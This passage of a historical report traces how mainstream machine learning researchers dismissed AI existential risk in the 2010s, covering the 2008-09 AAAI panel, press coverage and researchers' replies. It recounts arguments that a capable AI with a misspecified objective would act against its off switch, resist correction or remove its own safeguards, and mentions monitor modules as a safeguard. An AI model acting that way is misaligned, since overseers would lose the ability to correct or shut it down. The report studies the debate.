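# Dismissal of AI existential risk in mainstream machine learning during the 2010s

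## What was dismissed, and the possible reasons for agreement

Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by learning from data, came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. Through most of that decade, its leading figures usually dismissed the idea that AI might some day pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers could lose professional standing for taking the idea seriously, but not for calling it science fiction. Dismissal stopped being the usual attitude in the 2020s.

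Dismissal here means treating the risk as not worth a researcher's attention, which is different from thinking it unlikely. A researcher could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred and still want many colleagues working on it, just as many people insure their homes against fire even though they think a fire is unlikely.

When so many well-informed people dismiss a danger, their agreement seems to be evidence that there is little to fear, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

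### The risk claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Surveys of researchers often use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

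The modest form of the risk claim is that if people build a system much more capable than themselves and give it an objective that is not quite the one they meant, the system could do great harm in pursuing that objective and could escape their attempts to correct it.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's classic textbook, set out the reasoning behind the concern in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Engineers build AI on what he calls the standard model, in which a person specifies a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. But people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, and in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expected this difficulty to make the standard model steadily less workable in practice. With a weak machine the gap matters little, because somebody notices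 the bad behaviour and changes the program. With a much stronger one, he argued, people could not rely on the off switch. A machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, so a capable enough planner will already have taken steps against the switch, even if it has no wish to stay alive.

This version of the claim gives no date or probability, and it does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. It is still open to criticism. "Could escape" is a much weaker claim than "will escape", and the step from a badly written objective to a machine that resists shutdown assumes a system that makes plans about the wider world, including its operators.

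The idea was old. Alan Turing, in a passage that Russell quotes, considered turning off the power and took little comfort from it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who cannot interrupt a fast machine should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors. He also thought that human survival depended on building the first one early, so his paper was not only a warning.

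### Four claims inside one word

A researcher who dismissed the risk might have had any of four things in mind:

1. AGI is impossible.
2. AGI is far off.
3. AGI would be safe.
4. Work on the safety of AGI is useless now.

Evidence that superhuman AI is far off may not show that it is impossible, but public remarks often mixed the two claims. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", which combines a claim about timing with one about possibility. Russell took the sentence to mean that superhuman AI cannot exist, and complained that the report gave no argument for this. His reading may be uncharitable, since the panel may have meant to reject only the science-fiction scenario of a robot race, but newspaper readers had no way to tell which it meant.

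The most famous dismissal was Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which expressed the belief that AGI is far off. That belief does not by itself show that safety work is useless now, because the answer also depends on how long the work would take. Russell gives the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, and argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence.

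Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, often argued that AGI would be safe because machines would have no destructive drives unless their builders put them in. This argument is about how AGI would behave, whenever it arrives, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI next year.

The remaining view is that safety work is useless now, which someone can hold while thinking the danger entirely real. The best argument for it is that nobody knows how AGI will work. Good had written of the machines that would follow the first one, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was not arguing against safety research, but a sceptic could use the line to do so. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than thirty objections to concern about AI risk. It classes "Too Far" as an objection about priorities, "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical objection,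 and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" as an objection to the research itself.

Some people held one of these claims without the others. In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed prominent researchers' public statements in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but when asked to clarify, he added that "we still need to think about it" and proposed ethics panels. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who also appeared regularly in articles telling readers not to worry, told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort in advance. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, believed that the early stages of AGI would be safe but later stages might not be, which made the early ones a good test bed. Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser,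 two leading advocates of work on the risk, expected AGI later than the average researcher in a then-recent survey did.

Alexander concluded that the two camps differed mainly over when to start preparing. That fits LeCun and Horvitz well, but it fits less well anyone who thought the danger would never be real. His list was also openly a counter-list, limited to eminent people who had expressed strong views about a near singularity or extreme risk. Still, what researchers said when pressed was often milder than the headlines, which spread more widely.

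### Whose agreement, and who relied on it

"Mainstream machine learning" here means the people who publish at the field's main conferences, NeurIPS and ICML; the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI; and the heads of the big industrial laboratories, such as LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu. It excludes philosophers such as Bostrom, public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and independent institutes with no standing at those conferences. The definition does not depend on opinion, and it includes some people who were worried about existential risk, such as Russell, McAllester and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind. "Consensus" in this history therefore does not mean unanimity, but the position that a member of the field could take without having to defend it.

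People outside the field relied heavily on researchers' dismissals of the risk. When Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates voiced concern, *Popular Science* answered that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried, and other outlets drew the same contrast. Slate Star Codex objected that these pieces kept quoting the same few people, especially Ng and LeCun. If so, the press sometimes presented the views of two or three researchers as the opinion of the whole profession.

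In October 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a report on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that made much of the early case for the risk, reproduces a passage from it in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In that passage, the office cited the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away, and a federal committee on technology agreed. The office still recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. It thus accepted one of the four claims, that general AI was far off, but did not accept another, that early work was useless.

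The fullest account of someone relying on the experts comes from a funder, Holden Karnofsky. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled encountering the argument for AI risk in 2007, when he was starting the charity evaluator GiveWell. To him the most important question was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and he guessed that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage. In a longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements as the most significant fact he had about it. His reasoning was sensible, since he did not feel qualified to judge the ideas directly, but it assumed that the experts had examined the argument.

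### Ways of arriving at the same opinion

Researchers may well have agreed because each of them weighed the evidence and arguments independently, without copying anyone else. On this explanation, people who worked with learning systems every day could see how little those systems did, and separately drew the obvious conclusion that existential risk was not a serious concern. Agreement reached this way is strong evidence. If three mechanics who have never spoken to one another all report that a used car has a cracked engine block, the buyer should walk away.

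In an informational cascade, people set aside their own evidence because they infer from others' behaviour that the others know better. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients waiting for a transplant who refuse a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it. Refusing can be reasonable, since earlier refusals may be evidence that something is wrong with the kidney. But once one patient refuses only because earlier patients did, the next patient sees a longer string of refusals with no more evidence behind it. The equivalent in machine learning would be a doctoral student who has never read the case for AI risk and assumes that senior researchers read it and found a flaw.

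In a reputational cascade, people voice the common view or keep quiet to protect their standing, whatever they believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State at the centre of a scare over buried chemical waste. A resident who doubts that the waste is dangerous joins in the alarm to avoid looking stupid or callous. Saying something in public other than what one believes in private, because of social pressure, is called preference falsification. (Kuran and Sunstein use a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misstating a belief about a risk, but this report uses the broader sense of preference falsification for simplicity.) When many people misstate their views, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately believe.

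The two kinds of cascade can reinforce each other. Later in the Love Canal example, a newcomer mistakes the doubter's feigned alarm for real alarm and becomes sincerely alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein were mostly concerned with exaggerated fears, but they noted that social pressure can also lead a society to dismiss a grave risk.

People can also err in the same direction independently, through motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because it is comfortable or useful to hold. Yampolskiy pointed to the careers, funding and stock options that depend on AI development continuing unobstructed. Those incentives certainly existed, but the same argument applies to safety researchers, whose careers depend on there being a danger to study. Yampolskiy is a safety researcher himself, and he likens some sceptics to climate change deniers.

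Shared training also produces agreement, even without self-interest, and people trained the same way may make the same mistakes. AI researchers shared a history of AI winters, periods when funding and respect for the field fell after large promises failed. In 2013, LeCun wrote, "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." Anyone taught that lesson would be wary of talk about superintelligence before hearing the details.

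### What the explanation does to the evidence

Suppose a hundred researchers say the risk deserves no attention. If each has thought it through separately, an outsider has close to a hundred independent opinions, and it would take a very good argument to outweigh them. If ninety-five took their view from the other five, the outsider has about five. If most of them are protecting their reputations, the count mainly measures how much disagreeing would damage a researcher's reputation. Shared training or a shared motive is an intermediate case, because the hundred judgements are genuine but their errors do not cancel out.

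Karnofsky came to give less weight to the field's dismissal of the risk after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the questions MIRI asked, or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, many of its points seemed new to them. He concluded that there were no hidden counterarguments, and that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject. This is second-hand testimony from one city and a small circle of friends, and by the time he wrote it down he had become an advocate of funding the work. But it raises the possibility, which talk of consensus tends to hide, that many researchers had formed no judgement at all.

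Even when experts judge separately and honestly, their judgements are better evidence for some claims than for others. People who build learning systems know a good deal about what those systems cannot yet do, which helps them judge whether AGI is near but helps much less in judging whether it would be safe. Even on timing, the experts' knowledge had limits. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away.

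These explanations for the agreement can't settle whether the risk was real. A cascade can lead people to the right answer, and someone with a motive to doubt a risk may still be right to doubt it. The same explanations can also apply to agreement among people who were worried. Much of the early concern came from the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI risk, and from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and that became a main funder of AI safety work. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which spread through one subgroup but not the wider society, and people who read the same website and apply to the same funders are obvious candidates for one.

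## Before 2014: reluctance to discuss human-level AI, and the AAAI panel

AI researchers learned to be careful about what they promised long before reporters began asking them about extinction. *AI winter*, an archived reference article, lists the setbacks that made them cautious. In 1973, Britain sharply reduced AI research after the Lighthill report, a critical official review. Over the next year, DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut back its support for academic AI. Funding returned in the early 1980s, but in 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs.

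Some researchers anticipated the second AI winter. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at AAAI's 1984 conference by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes the discussion. In his worst case, a large US military programme would fail, companies would lose interest and funding would dry up. "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else," he added. He thought this unlikely, but within four years the Lisp machine market had collapsed and the military programme had cancelled new spending on AI.

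McDermott wanted researchers to prevent an AI winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". If one person's extravagant claims could cost everybody their grants, colleagues owed it to each other to speak modestly. Although this rule was about promises rather than warnings, a warning about superintelligence implies a promise, since a machine has to be extremely capable before anyone needs to worry about controlling it. Such a warning could easily sound like more hype to someone who had lived through a winter.

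Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked in AI since its early decades, thought the caution had gone too far. In a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced on Ciro Santilli's personal website, Nilsson complains that concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some researchers. He had heard them say, "Now that we have made solid progress, let us not risk losing our respectability." Bostrom added that other founders of the field, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, had made similar complaints. These older men were comparing their successors with their own generation, so their testimony needs some discounting, but Nilsson was at least reporting what colleagues had told him.

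The AI winters can't fully explain the silence about danger. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes a 1965 paper in which Good called it "curious" that hardly anyone except science-fiction writers mentioned the need to control an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote this eight years before the first funding collapse, when researchers were still freely making large promises.

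### The move to narrow tasks

The winters also affected what researchers worked on. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank, also of Yale, complained that fewer people were working on the hard problems and more were building applications. He had heard that the conference was accepting only completed work, which left no room for new, half-formed ideas. He worried that students would believe a doctorate meant building "another expert system", a program that imitates a specialist's judgement in one subject.

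A decade later, Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one area and useless outside it. He predicted that the field was about to turn back towards general, humanlike competence. In 2005 he was still making the case in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, which proposed measuring progress by how many paid human jobs a machine could do. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), list some twenty technical tools that AI had produced and the fields using them, from genomics to business. He followed the list with the line "But Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI [human-level AI]. Why?", acknowledging that the return he had predicted in 1995 had not happened.

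Part of the reason is that performance on narrow tasks could be measured. In November 2007, DARPA held a race for driverless cars around a mock city in California. The cars had to cover sixty miles within six hours while obeying the state's traffic laws. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) reports that DARPA reduced 89 applicants to eleven teams, that six officially finished, and that the winner, a Chevrolet from Carnegie Mellon, took four hours and ten minutes and earned its makers $2 million. With a result like that, nobody could accuse the team of hype. Nilsson also describes Stanley, the Stanford car that had won an earlier desert race. Stanley was excellent engineering but had very little to do with general intelligence. Its vision system did not try to identify the objects in front of it, and used special-purpose routines only to decide where it was safe to drive.

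Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later became a prominent sceptic about AI risk, gives a kinder account of the same history. He wrote in 2018 that human-level intelligence was the goal that drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years, and that their failure to reach it showed only that it was "a very hard goal". In his view, they narrowed their work out of technical necessity, which is probably true of a great many of them. Whatever their reasons, by the late 2000s few researchers were trying to build the kind of machine discussed in the argument about superintelligence, so most had little professional reason to study that argument.

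### How AGI sounded around 2010

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the declared aim of building AGI. Legg used to bring up AGI with job applicants, including its timing and risks, to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers," he told TIME in 2023. He had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, had thought him "pretty crazy" for it.

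Hassabis seems to have felt the same pressure. A magazine profile republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him hesitating before the word "AGI" as he introduced his talk on approaches to building it at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. The profile's writer thought he was nervous about stating his ambition aloud, but that is a guess. Hassabis later told Fortune that when DeepMind started, "nobody was talking about AI", and said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that "everyone thought AI was a dead end". Neither claim can be literally true, since carmakers were paying universities for research on self-driving cars. Founders also have reason to remember their early days as lonely. In Legg's more specific account, people mainly thought his forecast was crazy, which is different from rejecting the risk.

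Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had less of a stake in the question because he had no company to promote. He wrote on his website that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the prospect of superhuman AI within twenty or thirty years. He expected this opinion to count against him. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he introduced it as "going out on a limb" among the serious scientists with whom he hoped to be counted.

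### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI, the field's main scientific society, did take up the question once before 2014. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Under the published terms of reference, members were to consider the prospect of computers matching or surpassing human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns that people could lose control of them. The terms cited Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected such machines to bring about a "singularity", a break in history beyond which prediction fails.

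The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanley. Neither Vinge nor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, was a member.

The AAAI panel divided its work among three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired the group on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's group was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but in the interim report its subject became "Shorter-Term Challenges". The chairs did not explain the change. It may have been only a change of name, but the report contained no estimate of timing.

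After several months of email and telephone discussion, members met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. The chairs wanted to evoke that example of scientific responsibility but also to limit the comparison. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own scientists called somewhat disappointing.

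The AAAI panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

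McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The other groups discussed many such challenges, including protecting privacy, making machines explain their reasoning, the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns, and who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

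### The missing reasons

The chairs recommended sharing the scientists' rationale, but their report does not include one. They traced the fears to novels, films and futurists, which has no bearing on whether the fears were correct. They did not reply to Good's argument, and they gave no probabilities or count of how many members held each view. The closest they came to a reason was the remark about disappointing progress, which bears on timing rather than safety.

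The two recommendations on the intelligence explosion also fit together awkwardly. Some members wanted research into how likely it was, while the group proposed telling the public that it was unlikely. The two positions are compatible, but the reassurance would have been more convincing after the research.

The interim summary was short, and the panel members may have had good arguments that they never wrote down. Those arguments belonged in the final report, which apparently never appeared. Horvitz and Selman (2012) still described the final version as not yet issued when they reprinted their summary in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. AAAI's page on the panel, still online in 2026, links to the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a newspaper article, but not to a final report.

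The reprint came with two replies. Vinge's was friendly, and especially welcomed the panel's interest in better collaboration between people and machines. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, was critical. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and argued that one might come in the not so distant future, perhaps from ideas drawn from neuroscience, such as "deep machine learning". He wrote that researchers should therefore ask now how long humanity would have before control became impossible, and that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

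Newspaper readers may have come away with nearly the opposite of the panel's message. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists, among its press coverage, a *New York Times* article from July 2009, a month before the interim report, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

The panel's members later took different positions on AI risk. Andrew Ng, who was at Asilomar, and Oren Etzioni, who was on the panel but is not among the 19 people named in the meeting's group photograph, became two of the best-known people to dismiss the risk publicly. Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich argued in 2015 that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk small and remote. Selman gave an account that same year of why opinion in the field had changed.

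### Dissent inside the field

McAllester, who had chaired the group that examined loss of control, was the panel's clearest dissenter. According to a Pittsburgh newspaper quoted by Slate Star Codex, he thought it inevitable that machines would come to design better versions of themselves, and called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". An acquaintance reported him as saying that this could happen within a couple of decades, though he would not commit to a date. He expected two milestones. First, people would converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Second, a computer would be able to improve itself and then repeat the process. The interim report's phrase "overall skepticism" did not indicate who disagreed, so readers could not have known that the chair of the group on loss of control held these views.

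Several dissenters outside the panel had ties to Lugano, Switzerland. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis there, arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, wrote about whether intelligence could explode. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a professor in Lugano and a leading neural network researcher, predicted an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued. Because the three were connected, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, and they were not equally worried about the outcome.

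The most widely available discussion of the risk was in the field's standard textbook, which some 1,200 universities used. In the third edition, published in 2009, Stuart Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, of Google, ended a list of possible harms from AI with the end of the human race. They explained that a system could misjudge the state of the world, pursue a badly chosen objective, or learn to behave in ways nobody intended, and they considered the last of these the most serious. As an example of a badly chosen objective, they imagined a machine that is told to minimise human suffering and concludes that it should kill everyone. They also discussed Yudkowsky's proposal to design machines to be friendly from the start. The discussion came in the second-to-last chapter, on philosophy, after 25 chapters on how to build AI, so a lecturer could easily leave it out.

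## 2014 and 2015: public warnings and the comparison with Mars

Russell and Norvig discussed the end of the human race in their textbook, but probably few people outside computer science departments read that chapter. Newspapers began covering the risk in earnest in 2014, and most of the people who drew their attention to it did not work in AI.

That May the *Independent*, a British newspaper, ran an article by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's effects in the short term depend on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Quartz's *Ethics bots could soothe fears about AI taking control of humanity* names all four men but credits the passage only to Hawking, by far the most famous of them, and not to Russell, the only AI researcher.

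Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in the summer. He argued that a machine of roughly human ability might improve itself very quickly, that it could then outmanoeuvre humanity, and that people would have to work out how to control it beforehand. He wrote that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he spoke of "summoning the demon" and leaned towards "some regulatory oversight", in remarks quoted in The Week's *Bill Gates*. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

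Bill Gates joined them in January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", but he expected machines to take over jobs for a few decades before they became intelligent enough to worry about. VentureBeat's headline, *Bill Gates says humanity should fear robots, Microsoft's research chief disagrees*, was much stronger.

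Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* for the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He argued for acting now even if human-level AI was not coming soon, on the assumption that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. He added that humanity could die as a side effect of a machine using every available resource for some other goal. He also admitted that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research. Few of the replies that followed addressed his point about preparation time.

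### How researchers replied

Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel, was one of the first researchers whom reporters contrasted with Gates. He was by then a head of research at Microsoft, the company Gates had co-founded. He said of the fear that people would lose control of some kinds of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected researchers to be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. He was predicting that people would do the safety work, which gives little support to the view that the work is unnecessary.

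In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote that a deep learning program might find a category that matched cats and still know very little about what a cat is. Bostrom's argument did not require a machine to be sentient or malevolent, however, so only Brooks's point about timing applied to it.

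Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, engaged with the book more closely, though he called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". He divided Bostrom's story into three parts: steady progress, a sudden intelligence explosion, and the rule of a single superintelligence. He accepted the first part and enjoyed the third as a "philosophical romp", but argued that the second conflicted with what computer scientists know. Faster chips cost more and more to manufacture, he argued, and physics limits how quickly a transistor can switch. He added that most problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete, a class for which no one had found a fast and exact solution. People get by, Littman wrote, because they "cheat", using rough mental models that give up accuracy for speed.

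That last observation weakens his own argument, because if people manage with approximations, a machine could surpass them with better ones, without solving any NP-complete problem exactly. His points about chips and costs are stronger, because they give a reason to expect self-improvement to be slow. But a machine could surpass people slowly and still have the wrong objective.

J. Mark Bishop took an unusual position in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He agreed with Hawking that the widespread use of autonomous machines posed an existential danger, but thought Hawking was wrong to worry about machines outsmarting everybody.

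### The Puerto Rico conference

Littman was also reacting to an open letter that had come out of a conference organised earlier that month by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit. On 2 January 2015 about seventy researchers gathered at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of discussion about AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI invited no reporters and would not release a full list of attendees, because it wanted people to speak candidly without worrying that their remarks would be attributed to them. Such rules are common, but this one suggests that the organisers thought some researchers would be more guarded in public.

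Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, explained to the conference how opinion had changed since then. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, include some details that the panel's report left out. According to the slides, the general feeling in 2009 was that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings about risk "came from outside AI", and panel members felt that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This explains the panel's mood fairly well, but it concerns the source and tone of the warnings and leaves open whether anyone on the panel had found a mistake in them.

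Five years later, Selman reported, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had built programs that could reason, search and plan, but had assumed that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman said that even Stanley, the car that won the desert race in 2005, drove "blind". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect those older techniques to the real world, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

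He added that nobody had predicted this. The core ideas of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. By the time these arrived, many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

If Selman was right, researchers changed their minds because of evidence about capabilities. He did not mention Hawking or Musk among his reasons. His account is good evidence that opinion was not simply following fashion, though he was one man speaking to people who had travelled to a conference on AI safety. He also warned that programs still lacked common sense. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person sees at once that "it" is the table.

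Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had been able to contain their experiments physically. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed and had many other uses. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one while it runs.

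He sounded more relaxed when he spoke to a reporter from Popular Science. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that the question was a job for "a few people". He doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, because the barriers "may actually be fundamental". These remarks don't directly contradict the slides, since a researcher can be impressed by machine vision and sceptical about superintelligence. But the conference audience heard that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching, while the magazine's readers were told that those extremely concerned about superintelligence were an "extreme minority".

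The letter itself caused more excitement than its authors wanted. In one headline that Littman collected, AI experts pledged to "Protect Humanity from Machines". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the magazine had to add a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject.

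### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

Popular Science soon returned to the subject with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The reporter explained that he had chosen his sources for their experience in machine learning, not for opinions they had already published. He also checked Musk's claim that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety. Musk had put money into a start-up called Vicarious to "keep an eye" on the field. The reporter asked Vicarious what it was doing about superintelligence and concluded that it was doing nothing.

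He then went further than his interviews supported, writing that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them "now or in the future". Yet the magazine's article on the open letter had acknowledged that some researchers were extremely concerned. His claim either ignored this minority or implied that they were not genuine researchers.

Other writers drew the same line between builders and outsiders that spring. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, set scientists against Gates and other "big names in technology" for *Fortune*. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced fears of his own in late March, and in April the researcher who wrote TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) introduced him as yet another pioneer "with no connection to artificial intelligence". Ramez Naam, writing in May in Marginal Revolution's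 *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. He quoted four: Oren Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. (Naam was careful to add that he was not an AI researcher either, though he had managed some.)

In Naam's selection, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, at least offered the argument that people wrongly equate intelligence with having a will of one's own. Some people had asked LeCun what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards. In Naam's excerpt, he responded that most of them were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists". But the question is reasonable whoever asks it, and Russell, who was both, was asking much the same thing.

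The researchers had reasons to be irritated. Yoshua Bengio told Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that people in his field worried about "fear-mongering", which might put off investors and students. He was also afraid that "crazy people" who believed the claims might "take people like us as targets". ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) summarises a panel held that summer, at which the president of the technology-policy think tank warned that doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds but still wanted work on safety precautions to begin. The panellists, who included Russell, put superhuman AI anywhere from 5 to 150 years away.

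### Scott Alexander's counter-list

Naam's post prompted Alexander to reply on Slate Star Codex with the list of concerned researchers cited earlier in this report. Alexander remembered people telling him, around 2007, to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk believed in it, people asked for real experts in the field instead. So he named ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good.

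Besides Russell, McAllester, Legg and others mentioned above, the list included Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. Sutton saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes. He told them that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Steve Omohundro, a former professor at Illinois, had argued that almost any advanced AI would develop basic drives, some dangerous. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was finishing a book that treated the singularity as both an existential threat and an opportunity.

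Alexander's twelve names refute the claim that no genuine researcher was worried, but they can't show how common the worry was, because he had gone looking for them, just as reporters had gone looking for Ng and LeCun. Some of the twelve are also poor examples of worried researchers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs, so his inclusion does much more to support the claim that superintelligence is possible than the claim that researchers feared it.

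Russell remarked in the post that he was finding that senior researchers who were not on the list, and who had never shown any concern in public, were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously. If he was right, newspaper quotations were a poor guide to opinion in the field. But he named nobody, and worried researchers probably find it easier to confide in a colleague who is known to be worried too.

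### Ng's comparison and its versions

Andrew Ng was well placed to speak as someone who built AI. He had taught machine learning at Stanford and founded Google Brain, the project whose neural network learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos, and was by then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company.

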